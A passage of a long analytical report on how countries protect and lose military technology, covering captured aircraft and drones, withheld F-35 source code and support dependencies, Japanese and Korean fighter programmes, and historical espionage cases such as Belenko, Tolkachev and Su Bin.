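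Nobody outside China knows how much use China made of all this. The investigators assumed that it would exploit everything, so their ratings describe a worst case, but they had no complete inventory of what the aircraft carried and may have missed some losses. By July 2001 the United States had detected no resulting change in Chinese communications. In 2010 the journalist Seymour Hersh wrote that American officials had not understood the full extent of the losses until late 2008, when the NSA intercepted Chinese messages containing details of planned American naval movements. He did not explain why anyone connected those messages with the EP-3.

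Changing the key every day cuts H, the useful life of the secret in the formula for expected loss, to about a day. A rival who needs longer than that to recover the key can read only old messages. Missile designers can borrow this idea only in part, because a seeker's method of recognising decoys stays useful for years.

### The drone that Iran copied

On 5 December 2011 an American RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy flying-wing reconnaissance drone, came down in north-eastern Iran. According to The Aviationist's *Iran's RQ-170 Clone Destroyed in US Strikes* (2026), an unidentified Iranian engineer said that Iran had misled the drone with false GPS signals, but it may instead have malfunctioned.

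The drone's protection is secret, but American officials claimed that onboard failsafes would prevent the theft of data, according to *Who Copied Who*, published by the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences. Fourteen months after the loss, Iran released footage from the drone's camera, recorded while it was operating from Kandahar in Afghanistan. If the footage is genuine, the failsafes did not prevent Iran from getting some of the drone's data. This failure may be minor. The designers may not have thought old video worth strong protection, and the footage does not show that Iran could read the drone's software.

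Iran displayed a full-sized copy in May 2014 and a smaller armed version, the Saeqeh, in 2016. At that time the Washington Institute's *Iran Shows Its Bounty* judged that Iran might be close to matching the Sentinel's aerodynamics but could still be years from copying its internal systems. Some observers wondered whether the copies were more than models and altered photographs, according to StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2018). Israel settled that question on 10 February 2018, when one of its helicopters shot down a drone of this family and Israeli officials displayed the wreckage. (StrategyPage identifies it as a Shahed 171, the full-sized copy, whereas KKrVA calls it a Saeqeh.)

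Firm evidence that Iran could fly a copy on a mission therefore came a little over six years after the drone was captured. The Soviet Union had its copy of the Sidewinder in limited service about two years after that missile was captured. Anti-tamper protection may have contributed to the difference, but Iran also had a much weaker aircraft industry, and a drone is harder to build than a 1950s missile.

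A promotional video from November 2023 shows workers removing drone bodies from moulds and fitting electronics. The bodies may be fibreglass, and some drones have propellers, which are hard to reconcile with stealth. On 2 April 2026 US Central Command released a video of a strike on one of the copies, though The Aviationist thought the targets might be decoys.

Iran is known to have learned mainly the drone's shape, which its engineers could measure from the outside and no encrypted chip could have protected. The copies are therefore weak evidence that anti-tamper protection failed, and also weak evidence that it worked, since Iran might have been unable to manufacture the Sentinel's sensors even with complete drawings.

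### Weapons recovered in recent wars

Russia has recovered a lot of Western equipment in Ukraine, from tanks to pieces of guided missiles. One of the most valuable items was a Storm Shadow, a British-French cruise missile that came down largely intact in 2023. Russian state media said specialists would study it. The missile's protection is secret, and Russia has not publicly shown what it learned or how long the work took.

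The best-documented failure of a Western weapon in Ukraine is that of Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by GPS. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that, according to confidential Ukrainian assessments, Russian jamming had reduced the share of shells that hit their targets to less than 10 percent within months. Anti-tamper protection cannot prevent this kind of countermeasure, because GPS frequencies are public and Russia could have built its jammers without opening a shell.

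The public evidence from 2025 and 2026 is thinner. During Israel's war with Iran in June 2025, Iranian media claimed that air defences had shot down several Israeli F-35s, but Israel denied it and Iran produced no convincing wreckage. Iran recovered some Israeli drones. As with the Storm Shadow, the drones' protection is secret, and displaying wreckage does not prove that anyone has extracted the software. Any detailed damage assessments of these losses are probably secret, as the EP-3 report was until Snowden leaked it.

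American engineers have copied an Iranian weapon too. In February 2026 the United States used its own variant of the Shahed, an Iranian attack drone, against Iran (Tripathi, 2026, *Evolution of the Shahed-136*). Russia had been firing Shaheds at Ukraine since 2022, so there was plenty of wreckage to study. A simple drone built largely from commercial parts has few secrets for anti-tamper to protect, and its main advantage is being cheap to produce in large numbers.

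### Why success is hard to measure

A foreign laboratory that gives up on a captured chip has no reason to announce it, and the weapon's owner may never find out. Suppose rivals obtain 100 protected weapons, fail to extract the secrets of 80, succeed with 20 and show off copies based on five. The public then knows of five failures of protection and no successes. It would know exactly the same if the rivals had obtained only those five weapons and broken every one. (These numbers are invented.)

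Captors also have different reasons for revealing or hiding what they learn. Iran wanted to impress foreign governments and its own public, so it displayed copies that may have been less capable than they looked. China did not say what it had copied from the EP-3. A state that has found a countermeasure has the strongest reason to keep quiet, because its enemy could change the weapon if it knew. The public record therefore probably exaggerates visible copying and misses some of the more harmful discoveries.

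The owners of lost weapons also have a stake in how serious a loss appears. They may play it down to reassure buyers, or stress the danger to get money for protection. Outsiders cannot check either claim while the details of a weapon's protection are secret.

Even Pentagon officials have lacked an agreed measure of success. A GAO web page from 2020 or earlier, *Ensuring the Effective Protection of Technologies Critical to U.S. National Security Interests*, lists anti-tamper among the programmes that should set performance metrics. GAO's *DOD Critical Technologies* (2021) found that the task force in charge of the Pentagon's wider effort to protect critical technologies had no metrics for judging whether protection was sufficient. The task force was considering letting each programme office assess its own protection.

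The same audit found that the Pentagon's anti-tamper office had received the 2019 list of critical technologies only informally. Officials who ran Foreign Military Sales could not recall receiving it. In August 2023 Pentagon officials said they were finalising their work on metrics. GAO lists the audit's other two recommendations as implemented, but not the one on metrics.

One workable way to estimate d, the delay that protection adds, would be to give an independent team a protected weapon and a fixed budget, and record how many months it needs to extract a known secret. A second team could attack an unprotected version, and the difference between the two times would be the estimate. The Pentagon's secret tests before export may already include something similar.

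## Withheld source code and controlled updates, from Japan's FS-X to the F-35

An aircraft can fly without its source code. A program called a compiler translates the code into numeric instructions for the aircraft's computers, and the seller can deliver those instructions and keep the source code. A rival that captures the aircraft will find no source code in it, however good the rival's laboratory is. This protection leaves the buyer dependent on the seller for software changes, which it will need for decades.

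### What a buyer can do with compiled software

The compiled version, also called object code, is a long series of ones and zeros. It gives no insight into the methods of the engineers who wrote it, according to GAO's *U.S.-Japan Codevelopment* (1990). A buyer can load it, fly the aircraft and change any settings the manufacturer left adjustable, such as radio frequencies.

Inspecting the software is much harder. Suppose a line of source code makes a radar ignore anything slower than a certain speed, and the programmer has added a comment explaining that this removes cars from the pilot's display. The compiler drops the comment and leaves only a comparison between two numbers. An engineer can find that comparison among millions of others but must then work out its purpose. For the same reason, a buyer cannot easily check that the software contains no hidden functions.

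A buyer that finds a fault could try to alter the compiled code directly. But a small change can cause errors elsewhere in the program, and the buyer lacks the manufacturer's tests for catching them. In flight-control software, one mistake can crash the aircraft. Many modern computers also reject any software that lacks the manufacturer's digital signature.

Adding a weapon is harder still, because it affects several programs. The aircraft's software has to identify the new missile, send it a target's position from the radar, show the pilot when the target is in range and adjust the flight controls for the extra weight. Britain chose the European Meteor missile for its F-35s but depends on Lockheed Martin to integrate it. In 2025, Britain did not expect the missile to enter service on the aircraft until the early 2030s.

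Information about enemy radars is usually stored in a separate data file, so a seller can let the buyer update that file without releasing any code. Buyers of some other American electronic warfare equipment can do this in their own countries, but the rules for the F-35 are stricter.

### Japan writes its own flight-control code

In the mid-1980s Japan wanted to develop a new fighter, the FS-X, by itself. American officials urged it to buy an American aircraft instead, and the two governments compromised on a modified F-16. Japan would pay for the development, then estimated at $1.2 billion, and American companies would get 40 percent of the work.

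The United States gave Japan more F-16 design data than it had given any earlier partner, but withheld the source code of the flight-control software, which it had not released to any country. The F-16 is deliberately unstable, which makes it agile, and only constant corrections by its computer keep it under control. Washington offered to have General Dynamics, the F-16's manufacturer, write the FS-X's flight-control software in the United States and deliver only the object code. A few Japanese engineers could watch the work but not take part. After the flight tests, American officials might reconsider whether to release the source code so that Japan could maintain the software.

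The rules were looser for the fire-control computer, which helps the pilot aim weapons. The Commerce Department wanted to withhold all of its source code, but the Pentagon persuaded the National Security Council to release a sanitised version. Pentagon officials told GAO that this gave Japan "the 'know what' but not the 'know why'". Besides protecting secrets, American officials wanted these limits to protect their aircraft industry, since flight-control software is also useful in airliners.

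Japan wrote its own flight-control software for the FS-X, although American officials doubted that it could. In GAO's *U.S.-Japan Cooperative Development* (1995), they called the software the only serious technical obstacle to the first flight. In October 1993 the US Air Force offered to test the software on American aircraft. Japan declined, and its officials reportedly said they did not need the help.

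The FS-X flew in 1995, about two years later than first planned, and entered production as the F-2. In *The International Development and Production of the F-2 Fighter*, Mitsuru Hamada, an engineer at the main contractor, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, describes writing the software in Japan as an advantage because it gave the design team a high level of freedom. The team enlarged the F-16's wing, fuselage and tail, and flight-control software has to match the shape of the aircraft. With American object code, Mitsubishi would have had to ask for a new version whenever it changed the shape enough to affect how the aircraft flew.

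Independence made the FS-X expensive. In 1990 its estimated price was $61 million per aircraft, against $28.6 million for the most advanced F-16, a difference of $4.2 billion over the planned 130 aircraft. Most of the difference had little to do with the flight-control code, since Japan also chose its own radar, wing and mission computer.

Mark Lorell, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, thought the American restrictions had defeated their own purpose. In Lorell (1995), *Conflicting U.S. Objectives in Weapon System Codevelopment*, he describes two groups in Washington working against each other. Defence officials wanted to give Japan enough F-16 data to stop it from developing its own fighter, while Congress and the Commerce Department restricted the data and so encouraged Japan to develop more itself. The result was a virtually new Japanese fighter. Its radar was the first active phased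 array on any fighter, according to Hamada. (Such a radar steers its beam electronically, using many small transmitters.)

However, Japan's defence researchers had wanted a national fighter from the start, so the refusal did not create that ambition. Lorell argues that once their government had accepted cooperation, they set out to change as much of the F-16 as possible. Several experts told GAO that the American contribution had given Japan significant technology that would otherwise have taken a great deal of time and money to acquire. The Pentagon replied that the benefit was smaller than they suggested, and that it had successfully protected sensitive technologies.

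The United States lost some control over Japan's aircraft industry, but the F-2 never competed with American fighters for foreign orders, because Japan did not export weapons of this kind. The F-2's engine was American, and US companies received about $1.2 billion of the development work.

### South Korea and the four refused technologies

South Korea had a similar dispute 25 years later, over whole technologies and not just code. It had agreed to buy 40 F-35As, and in return Lockheed Martin offered 21 technologies for a planned Korean fighter, the KF-X. Seoul also wanted four others, which needed special permission from Washington: an active phased array radar, an infrared search and track system, an optical targeting pod and a radio-frequency jammer.

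The US government refused in April 2015 to transfer the technologies to South Korea. According to Watching America's *Do You Still Have More To Say*, a translated Korean editorial, South Korea's defence minister later promised that his country would not pass them on, but the American defence secretary, Ashton Carter, refused again. A Lockheed official said in Defense News' *Tech Transfer Hobbles South Korea's Fighter Program* (2015) that no F-35 customer was receiving the radar technology. The news caused an uproar in Seoul, and the president's office began an investigation. South Korea had chosen the F-35 over the Eurofighter, whose makers had promised more generous technology transfers.

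South Korea's Agency for Defense Development had already been working on such a radar since 2006 but had not yet found a way to cool it, according to The Korea Times' *F-35 technologies crucial for future air warfare* (2015). European companies saw an opportunity, and Sweden's Saab offered to develop a radar jointly with South Korea, according to Defense News' *Seoul Debates Best Strategy To Acquire AESA Radar* (2015).

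In 2015 the manufacturer, Korea Aerospace Industries, proposed a first flight in 2021 and deliveries in 2025, according to FlightGlobal. The fighter, now called the KF-21, first flew in 2022, and the South Korean air force received its first production aircraft on 22 September 2026 (Satam, 2026, *First Production KF-21 Boramae Delivered to ROKAF*). The programme was only about a year late, so the refusal can have caused at most part of that delay. However, the first KF-21s can fight only other aircraft, and a version that can also attack ground targets is still in development.

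Developing its own technology also gave Seoul more control over exports than American technology would have. It had developed an earlier aircraft, the T-50 trainer, with Lockheed's help, and needed American approval to export it or fit a European radar. Singsit (2026), in *Domestic tech gives Seoul control over KF-21 exports, says GlobalData*, reports that control of the KF-21's key systems could increase its exports by reducing the need for foreign approval. Exports still need some foreign approval because the KF-21 has American-designed engines.

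In both countries the refusal preserved a lead, but a shorter one than Washington might have hoped for. The formula for expected loss treats T, the time a rival needs, as fixed, but a refusal can lead a buyer to spend more and so shorten T. In an invented example, a country would need 12 years to develop a radar on its existing budget, but doubles the budget after a refusal and finishes in six. The seller then gains six years of delay instead of 12, and the buyer ends up with a radar industry.

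Japan and South Korea could respond this way because they had capable engineers, research already under way and governments willing to pay. Few F-35 buyers have all three, so Washington takes less risk in refusing them.

### How Washington kept control of the F-35

The F-35 was supposed to be a shared project from the beginning. Britain contributed about $2 billion to its development, more than any other foreign partner. In March 2006 Lord Drayson, the minister for defence procurement, told American senators that Britain could not buy the aircraft unless it received the technology to operate and upgrade them independently. The two governments were also arguing over an American plan to cancel an alternative engine that Rolls-Royce was helping to develop.

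In May 2006 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair announced that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade and maintain its F-35s while keeping "operational sovereignty" over them. Britain signed the agreement for the next phase of the programme that December. The public announcement in May did not mention source code, so each government could interpret it in its own way.

The American interpretation became clear in November 2009, when Jon Schreiber, who headed the programme's international affairs at the Pentagon, told Reuters that no partner would get the source code, not even Britain. An American facility would change the software and distribute new versions to all operators. Britain had also asked for its own laboratory to reprogram its aircraft. According to the defence writer Bill Sweetman, quoted in TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, Washington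 firmly refused that request in 2009 because it judged that the partners were committed and would trust it to act in good faith.

Laboratories in the United States instead prepare the partners' mission data files, the libraries that let an F-35 recognise threats and targets. One US Air Force unit, the F-35 Partner Support Complex, programs and tests these files for 11 countries, including Britain, Japan, Israel and Poland. The countries pay all the unit's costs, but US policy bars them from running independent tests outside the continental United States. This is a serious restriction, because an air force needs to test a new file against simulated enemy radars before trusting it in combat.

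Companies that build parts of the F-35 also see little of its software. BAE Systems, the largest equipment supplier outside the United States, knows how its own parts connect to the aircraft but not what happens inside the systems they connect to, according to Hunt (2025), *Access denied?*.

Israel is the only country allowed to operate its F-35s outside the American logistics network, install its own software and carry out major maintenance independently. It also has a specially equipped F-35 for testing changes. It still needs spare parts from abroad, and there is no public evidence that it has the source code of the core American software. An air force can add its own software without that code if the aircraft has a suitable interface, much as a phone's owner can install an app without seeing the operating system's code.

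In 2019 the United States, with the support of other partners, removed Turkey from the F-35 programme because it had bought the Russian S-400 air-defence system. American officials feared that F-35s flying every day within range of S-400 radars would help Russia learn how to detect them. The United States also withheld aircraft that Turkey had already paid for. Turkish factories made more than 900 parts for the F-35, and the Pentagon expected to spend at least $500 million replacing these suppliers. Turkey put more effort into its own stealth fighter, the Kaan, which first flew in 2024, though with American engines.

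### What an F-35 needs from the United States

If Washington cut off a country that already had its F-35s, the aircraft would still fly the next morning. How quickly they became less useful would depend on what the air force had in stock and whom it was fighting. No government has published a timetable, so the speeds in this table are rough judgements.

| American support | What it provides | Effect of losing it | Speed |
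|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics network | maintenance records, parts orders, mission planning | slower repairs and poorer planning | days to weeks |
| Spare parts and repairs | replacements for worn or broken parts | aircraft stop flying one by one | weeks to months |
| Mission data files | up-to-date library of threats | aircraft misidentify or miss new threats | days in a war, perhaps years in peacetime |
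| Software releases | corrections and new weapons | aircraft stop improving | years |

The logistics network is called ALIS, and a newer system, ODIN, is gradually replacing it. The network tracks parts and repairs, and crews use it to load plans and data onto the aircraft before a mission. The plans include the "blue line", a route that accounts for enemy air defences and the F-35's visibility to radar. A pilot can still fly the mission without it, but an enemy is more likely to detect the aircraft. The public does not know how much of this work a squadron could do on its own computers if it lost its connection to the network.

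The fleet's flying life would probably depend on spare parts. Lockheed Martin and the engine maker, Pratt & Whitney, hold much of the technical data needed for repairs. Many electronic units are sealed, and air forces have to send them to approved facilities because nobody in their own country knows how to repair them. The stealth coating also needs special equipment. According to TWZ, smuggling parts or buying them on a grey market would be extremely difficult, if not impossible.

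Suppose a country has 40 F-35s, of which 24 can fly, and each month without deliveries grounds 10 percent of those still flying. It would have about 13 working aircraft after six months and seven after a year. (These numbers are invented.) Mechanics could slow the decline by taking parts from grounded aircraft, but the F-35 is hard to maintain even with full support. GAO found that only 25 percent of the fleet could perform all of its missions in fiscal year 2025, according to Scanlon (2026), *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds*.

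A mission data file keeps working after the updates stop, but it becomes less accurate as enemies introduce new radars or change the signals of old ones. This can happen quickly in a war. Russian jamming made the Excalibur shell ineffective in Ukraine within months. An air force that only patrolled its own borders might manage with an old file for much longer.

Software releases are the least urgent. Lockheed Martin has said that they are optional and that the aircraft and its weapons keep working if a customer delays an upgrade. But without new releases, the customer could not fix faults or add weapons, and would miss later parts of the Block 4 upgrade.

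### The "kill switch" dispute

In March 2025 the Trump administration suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it. European newspapers began to ask whether the United States could also disable its allies' F-35s by remote control. General Frederik Vansina, the head of Belgium's armed forces, said he had no indication that this was possible. The Swiss defence ministry said that nobody could block the aircraft by interfering with its electronics from outside, and that Switzerland needed no one's consent to use it in its own defence. The Pentagon office that runs the programme said there was "no kill switch".

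There is no public evidence of a hidden switch that would let the United States ground a buyer's F-35s. But a buyer without the source code cannot easily rule one out, so it has to rely partly on the Pentagon's assurances. A better reason to doubt that the switch exists is that an enemy that discovered it might be able to ground American F-35s too.

Several experts replied that Washington does not need a kill switch. Stacie Pettyjohn of CNAS told Breaking Defense in *No, there's no 'kill switch'* that without maintenance, spare parts and access to American computer networks, foreign F-35s "would quickly be hobbled". They could fly without software updates, but enemy air defences would be much more likely to shoot them down. The UK Defence Journal reached a similar conclusion about Britain's aircraft but expected a slower decline. British ministers said that Britain was free to use its F-35s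 when and where it chose. The ministers and the experts can both be right, because a country that is free to order missions may later lack the parts to fly them.

Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, accepted that the dependence was real but thought critics were focusing on the wrong part of it, because an air force that also relies on American satellites, intelligence and munitions would be in serious trouble with any fighter. In RUSI's *If there is a ‘kill switch’ in the F-35* (2025), he estimated that full independence from the United States would probably take "a decade of vast investment".

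An incident in October 2026 strengthened the critics' case. Ukrainian forces reported that their Starshield satellite terminals, a military version of SpaceX's Starlink, had stopped working properly above about 160 kilometres an hour, which disrupted their fast drones. *The F-35's Software Dependencies* (Marinero, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the US military and ultimately the president decided any such limits. Reports disagreed about who had ordered this limit. The comparison with the F-35 is limited, because a satellite terminal depends constantly on the provider's network and an F-35 in flight does not. But the incident showed that someone in the United States could restrict equipment that an American partner was using in a war.

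### Could a buyer "jailbreak" an F-35?

In early 2026 Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, said it was possible to "jailbreak" an F-35, as some people do with their phones, so that it would accept software from other suppliers. Schneier (2026), in *Jailbreaking the F-35 Fighter Jet*, cites the remark as a sign of growing concern about dependence on the United States, without judging whether it is true. Tuinman did not explain how the jailbreak would work, and the Dutch government has not demonstrated it.

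The idea has some basis, since the Dutch legally possess the aircraft and could spend years studying them, and researchers have repeatedly found ways around the protection of commercial chips. But making the aircraft accept foreign software would be only the first step. Dutch engineers would then have to write software that worked with millions of lines of American code they could not read, and prove that it was safe to fly. A modest addition, such as a new display for the pilot, might be feasible. Replacing the software that combines data from the aircraft's sensors would be closer to the task Japan took on with the FS-X.

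A jailbreak would not supply spare parts either. According to Pettyjohn, a country that lost American maintenance would struggle to keep its aircraft flying for long, whatever software they used. A country that jailbroke its aircraft while it still had American support would risk losing that support. Jailbreaking therefore makes most sense as a last resort for a country the United States has already cut off, and even then only for as long as its spare parts last.

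### Secrecy, profit and influence

American officials mostly justify withholding the code by the need for secrecy. Russia and China would learn a great deal about the F-35's strengths and weaknesses from its software. The risk of a leak rises with every country that has a copy. If each of the 19 foreign partners and customers had a hypothetical 2 percent chance of losing the code, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would lose it would be 1 − 0.98^19, or about 32 percent. Withholding the code from customers does not prevent theft from the manufacturers, and hackers have stolen F-35 design data from contractors.

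Secrecy is only part of the explanation. Lockheed Martin keeps much of the technical data even from the US government, which has struggled for years to get enough of it to take over more of the maintenance. The risk of leaks by allies does not explain withholding data from the Pentagon, so a commercial motive is more likely. A manufacturer that controls repairs and upgrades can expect to earn money from an aircraft for decades after selling it.

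Control of support also gives Washington political influence, whether or not that was intended. It could punish Turkey by withholding deliveries, without damaging any Turkish aircraft. Israel's exception suggests that politics can also loosen the controls. Giving one country in a war zone freedoms that Britain and Japan do not have would be hard to justify if secrecy were the only concern.

These aims call for different measures. Washington could protect its secrets by continuing to withhold the source code, while giving trusted buyers a large stock of spare parts and letting them test mission data in their own countries under guard, though the tests might reveal how the aircraft identifies radars. This arrangement would also greatly reduce Washington's influence and slightly reduce Lockheed's income, which may be why the United States has not offered it to most buyers.

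### Buyers' objections and their alternatives

Buyers began to complain long before 2025. Two partners threatened to leave the programme over problems with the aircraft, according to Pentagon documents described in Insinna (2019), *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here’s why they didn’t*. ALIS caused particular friction because it passed information about foreign air forces' operations to the United States. Several countries have since worked on ways to withhold their most sensitive data. Buyers can also find it hard to learn how the programme is doing. In 2026, for the first time in two decades, the Pentagon blocked publication of an annual report on F-35 production and modernisation, and Britain had not seen it, according to Allison (2026), *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report*.

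The programme office replies that well-established agreements guarantee every operator the support it needs, and that the aircraft's strength lies in its global partnership. This is partly right. A common design spreads the cost of upgrades over many countries, and some of the dependence is mutual. British companies make the F-35's rear fuselage and ejection seat, so a complete break with Britain would disrupt American production too. Cutting off an ally would also alarm other customers. But the United States could replace British suppliers over several years, as it replaced Turkish ones, and Britain would have no other stealth fighter to fly in the meantime.

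In March 2025 Canada said it would review its purchase of nearly 90 F-35s, of which it had firmly ordered only 16, and Portugal also began to rethink its options. But demand for the aircraft has remained strong. Lockheed expected Europe alone to have about 600 by 2035, and Saudi Arabia has asked for 48. In October 2026 the Pentagon and Lockheed agreed on a ten-year framework for 850 more, subject to approval by Congress, according to Satam (2026), *Pentagon, Lockheed Martin Reach 10-Year Framework Agreement for 850 F-35s*. No one else offers a comparable aircraft in such numbers, though buyers may dislike the conditions.

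Britain, Italy and Japan, which all fly the F-35, are trying to change that by developing a new fighter together. Their officials said in May 2025 that no partner would face restrictions on access to the aircraft's systems and software, and that each could develop its own version. Hunt suggests this may reflect dissatisfaction with how the United States exports its best weapons. In Japan, the new fighter will replace the F-2, for which the country had to write its own flight-control code.

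If the three partners sell their fighter to other countries, they will face a problem like the American one. Each partner will hold the full source code, so a leak from any one of them could harm all three, and every new member with the same rights would add to the risk. The partners have not said whether ordinary customers will also get the code.

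## Secrets lost through spies, defectors and suppliers

A rival can learn a weapon's secrets from an exported or captured example, as when Egypt passed on its MiGs and Iran copied a drone that came down on its territory. But a pilot can also defect with the version his own air force flies, an engineer can photograph the design documents, and a hacker can copy the manufacturer's files, all without having to get through an anti-tamper coating or extract an encryption key.

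### Belenko's MiG-25

On 6 September 1976, Lieutenant Viktor Belenko left a training flight in the Soviet Far East and landed his MiG-25 at Hakodate, a civilian airport in northern Japan. The MiG-25 was a very fast interceptor that Western air forces feared and had observed mainly from a distance. Belenko's was the Soviet version, not an export model, and had left the factory less than a year earlier.

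Washington wanted to examine the aircraft, and Moscow wanted it back. ADST's *A Very Japanese Arrangement to Dismantle a Soviet MiG-25* (2018) gives the account of Nicholas Platt, an American diplomat. He and Japanese officials agreed to tell Moscow that the landing gear was damaged, and that they would have to take the aircraft to an air base and dismantle it before shipping it home. (Platt names the base as Chitose, but documents from the time say Hyakuri.)

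Eleven American specialists at Hakodate had five days to photograph, measure and X-ray the aircraft, make clay impressions and take metal samples. Their early findings are in *Japan* (1976), a file of declassified documents at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library that includes a Defense Intelligence Agency report. The radar used vacuum tubes and showed no sign of being able to pick out low-flying aircraft below it. The main structure of the wing was welded steel, and many cockpit panels and switches were identical to those of late MiG-21s. The analysts reported "no surprising technological advancements".

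*Bonanza or Bust?*, a magazine article from that November, called the aircraft a crude, early version of the MiG-25, but the intelligence report describes it as representative of the newest production. Although the MiG-25 was worse than expected in some ways, Belenko gave its speed limit at sea level as 640 knots, 100 knots above the American estimate. The analysts thought the steel skin probably explained the difference.

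Belenko's defection mostly revealed the MiG-25's performance, and some of its design. There is no good evidence that this saved American engineers any development time. The F-15, which the US Air Force had designed partly to counter the MiG-25, was already entering service. American planners benefited because they could stop preparing for a more capable aircraft than the MiG-25 actually was.

A note of 30 September in the same Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library collection says that the inspection would not meet some American requests because they required detailed testing and laboratory work. The radar antenna had 15 inputs whose functions the specialists could not readily work out. Japan sent the aircraft home in 30 crates, according to CIA's *Former Soviet Pilot Viktor Belenko's Knee Pad Notebook with Flight Data*, but Belenko stayed in the West and answered questions for months. He could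 also describe the MiG-25's successor, which inspecting the aircraft could not have revealed.

The Soviet Union then replaced much of what the Americans had seen. According to Testpilot.ru's *MiG-25PD (product 84D) «FoxBat-E»*, an enthusiasts' page, the government ordered an urgent upgrade within four days. The new version had a radar derived from the MiG-23's, an infrared sensor and improved missiles. Factories built more than 150 of them, and by 1983 repair plants had refitted all the older interceptors. The aircraft that Moscow exported to Iraq, Syria and Algeria had the older type of radar. Exporting it revealed little, because the Americans had already examined it.

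American specialists reportedly estimated that the re-equipment cost $3 billion. That figure comes from a Soviet engineer who had heard it on the radio and was using it to argue for higher pay from the CIA. Moscow would have had to improve such an old-fashioned radar eventually, so Belenko was not responsible for the whole cost.

### Tolkachev's documents

Adolf Tolkachev was an engineer who designed radars at a Moscow research institute. Royden (2003), in *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky*, tells his story from the CIA's files. Tolkachev first approached the agency's Moscow chief at a petrol station in January 1977. The CIA feared a trap and ignored him four times. In December he sent a letter with two pages about the electronics of a Soviet aircraft, and wrote that he wanted to do "what Belenko did". He met a CIA officer for the first time on New Year's Day 1979.

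At that meeting he handed over 91 pages of notes, with formulas, diagrams and exact specifications. Over the next six years he delivered hundreds of rolls of film. The documents covered fighter radars, weapon-aiming systems and surface-to-air missiles, some of them not yet fully operational. He also told the CIA that he had described the new technology for the MiG-25. If he was right, the Soviet Union spent years replacing a compromised radar with one that was also compromised.

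These secrets covered both design and performance, and the Americans used them mainly to plan their own weapons and countermeasures. In May 1979 military officials told a CIA seminar that the material had saved them "up to five years of R&D time". According to a Defense Department memorandum that December, it had also led the US Air Force to change course entirely on a multimillion-dollar electronics package for a new fighter. Another memorandum in July 1980 estimated that the information would keep its value for at least eight to ten years even if the Soviets discovered the spying, because they would need that long to design, test and deploy replacements.

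All of this comes from the people who ran Tolkachev or received his material, and Royden is a retired CIA officer. The five-year figure is an upper limit, and officials gave it after seeing only a small part of what he eventually delivered. The electronics package is stronger evidence, because the US Air Force changed an expensive programme in response. A task force also kept working through his documents until about 1990, five years after his arrest.

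In the formula for expected loss, documents like these reduce T, the time a rival needs to develop countermeasures, to almost zero. At the invented loss of $100 million a year used earlier, eight to ten years of use would cost the owner $800 million to $1 billion. Anti-tamper protection would not reduce this loss, since nobody had to open a radar. Downgrading exports would not reduce it either. Moscow had given the MiG-23MS an inferior radar so that foreigners could not study the better one, but Tolkachev was passing on documents about Soviet fighter radars from inside the country.

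The ordinary document controls at Tolkachev's institute worked for a short time. At first he could borrow secret papers from the library, photograph them at home during his lunch hour and return them by evening. In December 1979 the institute began to make borrowers leave their building passes at the library. This stopped him from taking papers out of the building, so he had to photograph them in the men's toilet with a tiny camera.

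Two months later the institute dropped the rule. The women who made up most of its staff had complained that they could not get their passes back to go shopping at lunchtime, when the library was closed. In June 1980 Tolkachev delivered almost 200 rolls of film, more than at any other meeting.

Tolkachev knew that if the KGB ever suspected a leak, it would identify him from the library's sign-out cards. But Edward Lee Howard, whom the CIA had prepared to handle him in Moscow and then dismissed, almost certainly betrayed him. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, also gave Tolkachev's name to the KGB. The KGB arrested Tolkachev in 1985, and the Soviet Union executed him the following year.

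### Su Bin and the aircraft makers' files

Hackers can copy more documents in an afternoon, without entering the country, than Tolkachev delivered in six years of secret meetings. In March 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman, pleaded guilty in California to conspiring with two people in China to break into the computers of Boeing and other American companies between 2008 and 2014. American officials identified the two as Chinese military officers.

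Su's main contribution was choosing what to steal. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Systems Sentenced*, one of the hackers emailed Su lists of the files on a company's computers, and Su told the hacker which to take. Su then translated some of the stolen material into Chinese. The conspirators also wrote reports on the material's value, addressed to Chinese military intelligence. Su was sentenced to 46 months in prison.

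The court papers give the most detail on the C-17, a large military transport aircraft. One list of files was 1,467 pages long, according to Defense One's *US arrests Chinese aerospace exec in hacking conspiracy* (2014). One of the hackers claimed to have stolen 85,000 C-17 files. Segal's *After Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Hacking, What's Next for US-China Relationship* gives a total of about 630,000 files. Hackers have reason to exaggerate when they report to their superiors, and a file count reveals little about what the files contain.

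Su also admitted exchanging emails which showed that the group had stolen documents on the F-22 and F-35 fighters. Investigators described these as drawings of F-22 parts and a test-flight plan for the F-35. The drawings are design secrets, while the test plan is closer to a secret about how fighters are developed. A rival could use it to learn what to measure in a new fighter and in what order, which an engineer could not learn by taking an F-35 apart.

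The prosecutors had to value the theft, but did so for only seven C-17 manuals. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016) estimated that the manuals had cost between $1.5 million and $1.9 million to produce. The defence's expert, who had not seen them, put the cost at about $742,000. At the prosecution's rate of $200 an hour, the prosecution's estimate equals roughly 7,600 to 9,400 hours, or four to five years of work for one engineer. That is a small saving for a programme that employs thousands, but the seven manuals were a tiny fraction of the files.

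Nobody established in court how much time China saved. In one email, quoted in Defense News' *Chinese Businessman Pleads Guilty of Spying on F-35 and F-22* (2016), Su wrote that F-35 material would let China "catch up rapidly with U.S. levels". But he hoped to sell the data, so the claim was partly a sales pitch.

AINonline's *Cyber Warfare Episode Plays Out in Court Case* (2016) reports that people have credited his data with helping China develop the Y-20, a transport aircraft that looks much like the C-17. The data could have helped, but it can't account for the whole design, because China had started the Y-20 several years before the C-17 theft around 2010. The aircraft first flew in January 2013.

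### Other thefts of F-35 data

Others besides Su's group were interested in the F-35. In 2009 The Wall Street Journal reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data about the aircraft. They had not reached the most sensitive material, which was on computers not connected to the internet. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published by Der Spiegel in 2015 attribute a theft of F-35 data to China and list radar details and engine drawings among the losses.

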